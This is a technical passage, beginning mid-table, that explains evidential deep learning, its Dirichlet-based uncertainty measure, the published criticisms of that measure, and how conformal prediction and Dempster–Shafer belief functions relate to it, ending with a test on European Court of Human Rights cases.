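| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.24 |
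| (100, 100, 100) | 99, 99, 99 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| (8, 1, 1) | 7, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities, so a softmax output would be the same for both. In the first row nothing is known, while in the second there is plenty of evidence but it is evenly divided, as after thousands of tosses of a fair coin. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, call the first condition vacuity and the second dissonance, a distinction close to Denœux's between ignorance and conflict.

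The size of u depends on the convention for W, the weight of the prior. Jøsang's general formula is u = W/(W + total evidence), and he sets W to 2 however many classes there are. EDL in effect sets W to K, the number of classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of 40 units of evidence for one of ten classes, which makes u = 10/50 = 0.2. With W = 2, the same evidence would give u = 2/42, or about 0.05.

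### How the network learns to output evidence

An ordinary classifier needs only two changes, to its last layer and its training objective. Instead of softmax, the last layer applies a function that never returns a negative number. The 2018 version uses ReLU, which keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. Scores of 7, −2 and −1 therefore give the evidence in the third row of the table. With two classes, softmax gives the same output for scores of 5 and 5 as for 0 and 0, but u is now 0.17 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

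Nobody can label a photograph with the right amount of evidence, so the network has to learn it from class labels alone. Let y_k be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the squared error between the labels and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. With p̂_k = α_k/S, it splits into two parts:

L = Σ_k (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ_k p̂_k(1 − p̂_k)/(S + 1)

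The first part of the loss is the error of the mean prediction, which falls as evidence for the true class grows relative to the others. The second is the variance of the distribution, which falls as the total evidence grows. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance part is always smaller than the error part, so fitting the labels takes priority. They also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results.

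This loss still allows some evidence for wrong classes as long as the true class has more, so a third term penalises that evidence. The term sets the true class's parameter to 1, which removes the evidence for that class, and then calculates how far the resulting distribution is from the uniform one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The penalty's weight rises from zero to one over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), because a full penalty from the start could lead the network to give no evidence for difficult images that it would later have learned to classify.

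These are the three terms for some possible outputs, with the penalty at full weight:

| Parameters | True class | Error | Variance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 1) | First | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.09 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Any | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.83 |
| (8, 1, 1) | Second | 1.46 | 0.03 | 1.93 | 3.42 |
| (100, 100, 100) | Any | 0.67 | 0.002 | 5.54 | 6.21 |

The loss is lowest when the network is right and has some evidence, and it is much lower when the network has no evidence than when it is wrong. This fits the aim of Sensoy and colleagues, who wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for an image that the network cannot classify correctly.

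The last row shows a side effect. Suppose an image is so blurred that three labels are equally likely. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and (100, 100, 100) would describe it well if the network had seen many such images. But whichever label the image has, the penalty counts evidence for the other two classes as misleading. If the evidence is equal for all three classes, the loss is lowest when there is hardly any evidence, with u above 0.9. Training therefore discourages the network from distinguishing ambiguity from ignorance, even though the formulas allow it.

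For an image that the network classifies easily, however, more evidence for the true class always lowers the loss. No finite amount is therefore best, and the amount the network reaches depends on how flexible it is and how long it trains. No term in the loss deals with unfamiliar images, because the training data contain none. Such an image can get a high u only indirectly, by lacking the patterns that produce evidence.

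### The experiments of 2018

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method with LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, EDL had an accuracy of 99.3% and the softmax network 99.4%. On five of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), EDL reached 83% and softmax 76%. A Bayesian neural network and dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, both reached 84%, and an ensemble reached 79%. The comparison only needed to show that EDL lost little or no accuracy, and these results were enough to show it.

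The main tests used unfamiliar images. The digit classifiers received pictures of letters, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers received the five classes left out of training. No answer could be right, so the best output was a spread-out set of probabilities, which has high entropy. EDL's entropy was clearly higher than that of every other method. The same was true of its wrong answers on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a classifier. On altered digits, dropout kept the highest accuracy but still gave its wrong answers high confidence. The ensemble was excluded from the adversarial test because its training already included adversarial images.

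Another demonstration gradually rotated a digit 1 through 180 degrees. The softmax network classified it with high confidence as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130. EDL's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

These results made the method well known, but they came from two collections of tiny images, small networks and at most ten classes. The accuracies were reported without a margin of error for variation between training runs. To treat all methods alike, the comparisons measured uncertainty by the entropy of the expected probabilities instead of u. The evidence for u itself was the rotated digit and a plot in which accuracy rose to 100% as the classifier rejected more of its uncertain predictions. EDL's advantage over ensembles did not hold in Sulc's 2026 comparison, where an ensemble was clearly better at picking out unfamiliar images.

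### Regression and costly mistakes

In 2020 Alexander Amini and colleagues extended the approach to regression, where the answer is a number such as the distance to an object. Their network outputs four parameters that define a distribution over the mean and variance of the answer. They use the expected variance as the aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of the mean as the epistemic uncertainty.

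Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification*, deal with mistakes that differ in cost, such as missing an infection and raising a false alarm. The original method adds 1 to the evidence for every class. The new one adds a number β_k that reflects the costs:

α_k = e_k + β_k

Suppose β is 9 for "infected" and 1 for "healthy". With no evidence, the classifier gives "infected", the more cautious prediction, a probability of 0.9. With 190 units of evidence for "healthy", that probability falls to 9/200, or 0.045. The costs therefore affect the prediction only when the network is uncertain. The paper reports lower costs than with the original EDL and with the best existing method for cost-sensitive training. It also shows how to convert an existing classifier by replacing its output layer and retraining it with the EDL loss.

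The value of u matters more in this use, because it determines how far the costs override the network's own prediction. Yet Sensoy and colleagues use trial and error to choose the function that turns scores into evidence, selecting from ReLU, the exponential function and a smooth version of ReLU by performance on validation data.

### What remains of Shafer's theory

An EDL output is a valid mass function. The belief in class k is b_k, and its plausibility is b_k + u. But all the mass is on single classes and the whole frame, so the output cannot represent evidence that an image shows a cat or a dog but certainly not a ship. It cannot represent Ellsberg's urn either. Moving the mass of 2/3 from {black, yellow} to the whole frame would raise the plausibility of red from 1/3 to 1, although exactly a third of the balls are red. Subjective logic itself allows belief in sets through "hyper-opinions",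 for example when a colour-blind observer reports that a ball is red or green, but EDL uses only the simpler kind of opinion. Denœux's prototype network also assigns mass only to single classes and the whole frame.

The ignorance mass also behaves differently from Shafer's. Forty units of evidence for one class leave u at 0.2 if there are ten classes and at 0.71 if there are a hundred. Dividing the other classes more finely therefore increases u, even though the evidence is the same. The reported probabilities divide u equally among the classes, so with no evidence the probability of "no fever" is again 1/2 or 1/3, depending on how many kinds of fever are on the list. Sensoy and colleagues explain mass on the whole frame as meaning, for example, that "any class label is equally likely", whereas Shafer introduced it so that ignorance would not have to be expressed as equal probabilities.

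EDL does not use Dempster's rule. In Denœux's network, each prototype is an identifiable piece of evidence whose contribution can be examined. EDL has one network and one output, so it avoids both the independence objection and Zadeh's example, but only because it leaves out the combination of evidence, which was the purpose of Shafer's theory. Some later work restores combination. Sensoy and colleagues propose a way to merge EDL classifiers trained on different classes, and Sulc's network combines the outputs of three EDL heads.

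The word "evidence" has changed meaning the most. Shafer interprets a mass of 0.8 by comparing the evidence to a witness who is reliable with probability 0.8. For Jøsang, the mass can come from a count of observations. In EDL, a figure such as forty units of evidence is a network output that depends on the loss, the output function and the length of training. It represents neither a comparison with a witness nor a count of observations. The 2018 paper mentions Dempster–Shafer theory and cites an article by Dempster and a book by Jøsang, but nothing by Shafer.

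## Whether the uncertainty can be trusted, and what conformal prediction guarantees

If u in evidential deep learning measures epistemic uncertainty, it should be high for kinds of input the network has rarely seen and fall towards zero as training data accumulate. From 2022 onwards, several groups showed that the usual training losses do not make u behave this way.

### What labels can teach

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the training data contain no correct answer for how spread out an EDL network's Dirichlet distribution should be. An ordinary classifier can learn probabilities because labels are samples from the distribution it has to learn. If 70% of images of a certain kind show cats, about 70% of their labels will be "cat". An EDL network has to learn a distribution over such probabilities,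 and to learn it in the same way it would need a sample of probabilities. No such sample can exist, because the true probability for a given image is a single fixed number, and the spread of the Dirichlet distribution describes only the network's own lack of knowledge.

Minimising an average loss drives the spread to zero. Without its penalty, the 2018 loss is the error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the distribution. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses. The best mean for heads is 0.7, with an average error of 0.42. The variance adds 0.42/(S + 1), which is about 0.04 if the total S is 10 and 0.0004 if it is 1,000. The loss keeps falling as S grows, so the ideal output is complete certainty that the chance of heads is 0.7, just as it would be after 10,000 tosses with the same proportion of heads. Bengs and his co-authors prove this result for any convex loss averaged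 in this way, including the squared and logarithmic losses that EDL methods use.

A penalty for departing from the uniform distribution stops the evidence from growing without limit, but where it stops depends on the penalty's weight, λ, and on the coin. If the coin is heavily biased, a concentrated distribution improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. If it is fair, concentration gains very little, and the best output may be a flat distribution even after enough tosses to establish that the coin is fair. The penalty applies to every training example and so grows with the data, whereas the prior in ordinary Bayesian inference counts once and is gradually outweighed. One could lower λ for larger datasets, but as Bengs and colleagues point out, someone outside the network would then be setting its uncertainty.

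Their simulations illustrate this less well than their argument does. With λ = 1 and a fair coin, the entropy of the fitted distribution fell from 8.2 bits after 100 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, much as it would for a Bayesian. Raising both λ and the number of tosses tenfold left the entropy almost unchanged, which suggests the simulations counted the penalty once per dataset rather than once per toss.

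*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing the reported uncertainty with a reference, the spread of an ordinary network's predictions for one input when it is trained repeatedly on fresh datasets of the same size. This spread shows how far the predictions depend on which data happened to be available. In a simulation with 100 such datasets, networks with an averaged loss and no penalty reported almost no uncertainty. Networks with a penalty reported more, but the amount was still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data, and none of the values of λ tried made much difference. The paper describes the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples as a whole. It concludes that the results can rank inputs from more to less uncertain but have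 no meaning as amounts. It does not treat the reference as the truth, since the reference depends on the choice of network and training method. The reference also can't be computed this way outside a simulation, because it requires many fresh datasets.

### A target that ignores the amount of data

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what the ideal output is for a wide class of EDL losses. Take a logarithmic loss with a penalty of weight λ, and let ν = 1/λ. For a single image with the label "cat", the lowest loss comes from a uniform Dirichlet distribution with ν units of evidence added for "cat". Similar images may have other labels, and the best compromise divides the ν units among the classes in proportion to their true probabilities. The ideal output for input x is therefore

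Dir(α₀ + ν·η(x))

where α₀ is a list of ones and η(x) is the list of true label probabilities. For three classes this gives:

| True probabilities | ν | Ideal parameters | Reported probabilities | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 10 | (8, 3, 2) | 0.62, 0.23, 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 100 | (71, 21, 11) | 0.69, 0.20, 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 100 | (101, 1, 1) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 |

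With K classes, u is K/(K + ν) for every familiar input, whether the image is clear or ambiguous. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples. Where Jøsang's formula has a count of observations, this one has ν, which the designer chooses. The choice of ν also affects the aleatoric uncertainty, because a small ν makes the reported probabilities flatter than the true ones.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss. Its closed form applies to several successors of EDL but not to the original method. The squared loss of 2018 leads to a fixed target with no simple formula, and Shen's group analysed a simplified penalty that applies to all the evidence. The actual penalty exempts evidence for the true class, so the original loss has no finite target for a clear image. The main conclusion still applies, because the expected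 loss for an image depends only on the output and the true label probabilities, not on the size of the dataset.

Shen and colleagues also found that two proofs in the 2022 paper take the entropy of an infinitely concentrated distribution to be 0, when it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the theorem about small penalties fails. The other theorem was that uncertainty does not vanish if the penalty is too large. The fixed target implies a stronger result, that uncertainty does not vanish with a penalty of any size. The argument about losses without a penalty is unaffected.

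On real images, the successors behaved as the theorem predicts. When the researchers trained them on larger and larger samples, accuracy rose but the average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

### A detector of unfamiliar inputs

EDL methods nevertheless often do well at picking out unfamiliar images. Shen's group explains this by comparing them with energy-based detectors. These are classifiers trained to make the sum of their exponentiated scores large for familiar inputs and, if examples are available, small for unfamiliar ones. EDL training does nearly the same to the sum S, so S can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones without measuring ignorance.

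Two of their experiments support this reading. On CIFAR-10, detection generally improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. At 0.0001, the ideal u for ten classes is about 0.001 for every familiar image, so u makes little sense as an amount at the setting that works best for detection. In the other experiment, they replaced the EDL objective with a plain squared distance from the logarithms of the target parameters, and the resulting uncertainty maps on artificial data looked much the same.

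They propose training the network on a sample of probabilities for each image, which labels cannot supply. They draw 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training data, and train an ordinary classifier on each. A final network then learns to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits the hundred predictions for each image. When the data clearly support one answer, the classifiers agree and the distribution is narrow. The uncertainty of this "bootstrap" version did fall as the training set grew, and it was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar images and at flagging its own errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It uses only one network to make predictions, but a hundred classifiers must be trained first, and much of EDL's appeal was that it avoided such extra computation. The method also cannot detect a mistake that all hundred classifiers share, because it relies on their disagreement.

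### Replies and repairs

The replies of 2025 and 2026 mostly accept the criticism and then reinterpret u or change the method. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive EDL as a generalised form of Bayesian updating in which the network's evidence takes the place of observed counts. EDL uses one network, whereas a full Bayesian treatment would consider many, so they call u "distributional" uncertainty, meaning the uncertainty that remains if the trained network is taken as given. They accept that u need not reach zero with unlimited data. This position is consistent but concedes a lot, because u then leaves out doubt about the trained network, which is the uncertainty that more data should reduce.

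*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one that can have a separate peak for each plausible class. After training on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, the original EDL gave the ambiguous digits about the same uncertainty as pictures of clothing, while the new method distinguished the two. Yoon and Kim also report that the new method's uncertainty falls with more data. But the new loss is still an average over single labels, with no term for the size of the dataset, so the fall must come from how training proceeds rather than from the target the loss defines.

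Other researchers have fixed different faults in EDL or claimed less for it. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) deals with examples for which the network outputs no evidence. The gradients vanish on these examples, so the network cannot learn from them, although they are the ones it most needs to learn from. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies EDL to clicks on search results, keeps it as a useful heuristic and relies partly on stopping the training early. The software library *probly* (2026) still reports u as epistemic uncertainty. Its penalty weight, which affects u, is 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

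In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a check that needs only labels. It groups the cases for which a model reports the same distribution and compares the frequency of "yes" in each group with the mean of that distribution. Suppose two groups both have a mean of 0.7, but "yes" is right 70% of the time in the group with a narrow spread and only 55% of the time in the group with a wide spread. Hoarau's check detects the error in the second group, which ordinary calibration may partly miss because it pools the two. However, the check tests only the mean within each group. A network that gave every image the same u would pass if its probabilities were right, so the check cannot detect a fixed target.

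### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns the scores of any model into sets of labels that contain the true label at a chosen rate, without trying to measure ignorance. According to *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025), the early versions of 1998 and 1999 needed a separate model for each new case, and a version that trains only one model followed in 2002. Shafer co-wrote the theory's main exposition, the 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, with Vladimir Vovk and Alexander Gammerman. In 2008 he and Vovk published a tutorial for machine-learning researchers.

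The usual version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some labelled cases that the model has not trained on. Suppose there are 99 of these calibration cases and the target is 90%. Each case gets a score that is high when its true label surprises the model, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that label. The cut-off is the 90th smallest score. In general, for n calibration cases and an allowed error rate ε, Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, give the position of the cut-off as

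(n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85 and the model gives cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and horse 0.1, the scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and the set is {cat, dog}.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Under this assumption, if the new case is ranked with the 99 calibration cases, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and when it is, the set contains the true label. The proof does not require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be meaningful, but a poor model produces larger sets.

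The guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose 90% of patients are easy to diagnose and their prediction sets contain the right answer 98% of the time, while the sets for the other 10% contain it only 18% of the time. Overall coverage is still 90%. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases and no tied scores, coverage varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

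Coverage can also fail when new inputs differ from the calibration data, which is when a warning would be most useful. If someone shows a fox to a classifier of cats and dogs, no set of its labels can include the right answer. Weighted versions of conformal prediction are meant for milder differences. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) tests an EDL-style network on problems unlike those it was trained on. It uses a second classifier to estimate how closely the calibration cases resemble the test cases, and gives more weight to those that resemble them more. The guarantee then depends on those weights being right.

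### Reading conformal output as belief

The statisticians Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin connected Shafer's work on belief functions with his work on conformal prediction by interpreting conformal output as a plausibility function. To find a label's conformal p-value, one counts how many of the 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the label's score, adds 1 and divides by 100. The labels with p-values above 0.1 form the 90% prediction set. Cella and Martin treat these p-values as plausibilities, adjusted where necessary so that the highest is 1. The plausibility of a set of labels is then the highest plausibility among its members.

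If cat has a plausibility of 1, dog 0.3 and horse 0.05, the corresponding mass function puts 0.7 on {cat}, 0.25 on {cat, dog} and 0.05 on the whole frame. Neither Denœux's prototype network nor EDL can put mass on a pair such as {cat, dog}. The true label's plausibility is also 0.1 or lower in at most 10% of cases, a guarantee that Shafer's comparison with a witness does not provide. But Dempster's rule does not preserve this guarantee. Before renormalising, it multiplies each label's plausibilities together, and the product of two independent values that each meet the guarantee exactly can be 0.1 or lower in about 33% of cases.

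A belief function can also supply the score for conformal prediction. In the doctoral thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trained networks that predict belief functions over sets of classes and built conformal sets from their output for CIFAR-10. The coverage guarantee holds even if the belief function is badly wrong. However, the calibration data determine what the guarantee covers. Huang's group, for example, uses conformal prediction to build sets of probability distributions for a small model, and these sets contain a larger model's output at the chosen rate. The guarantee does not help if the larger model is wrong about the true label.

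### A test on human-rights cases

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, August 2026) tested conformal prediction applied to the output of Dempster's rule. The task was to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found at least one violation in each of 1,000 cases. The sole author works at JudicialMind, a legal-AI company. A simple statistical model scored each paragraph of a case's facts by the words it contained, and several methods then combined the scores. Cases averaged 20 to 25 paragraphs.

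Dempster's rule had an AUROC of 0.541, barely better than guessing, while a plain average of the same scores reached 0.834. Paragraphs about one case often describe connected events, so combining them by Dempster's rule can count the same evidence many times. Saka corrected for this overlap in another method, belief propagation, by damping its messages, but describes no similar correction for Dempster's rule. The result is therefore evidence against applying the rule to related facts as if they were independent, but we can learn little from it about how the rule would do with carefully separated evidence. An undamped Bayesian calculation in the same study also went badly wrong, giving 96% of cases a probability of violation of almost exactly zero.

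The conformal sets met their coverage target for every method, including Dempster's rule. Yet when a set based on Dempster's rule contained only one label, that label was wrong about three times in four. Coverage still met the target because most of the sets based on Dempster's rule contained both labels, and a set with both possible answers is never wrong. For example, if 90 cases in 100 received both labels and 7 of the other 10 received a single wrong label, coverage would be 93%. A lawyer who reads a 90% guarantee as "this answer is 90% likely to be right" would be misled, because the guarantee applies to all the sets together, not to the single-label sets alone.

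Limiting errors among the confident answers requires a different kind of calibration. After removing Dempster's rule, Saka chose thresholds to limit errors among the cases the system decided without a lawyer. With a target accuracy of 95%, the system decided 14% of the cases and was right on 96.8% of them. But only about a tenth of the 1,000 cases ended without a violation, and for that outcome errors exceeded the limit in 46% of random splits of the data.
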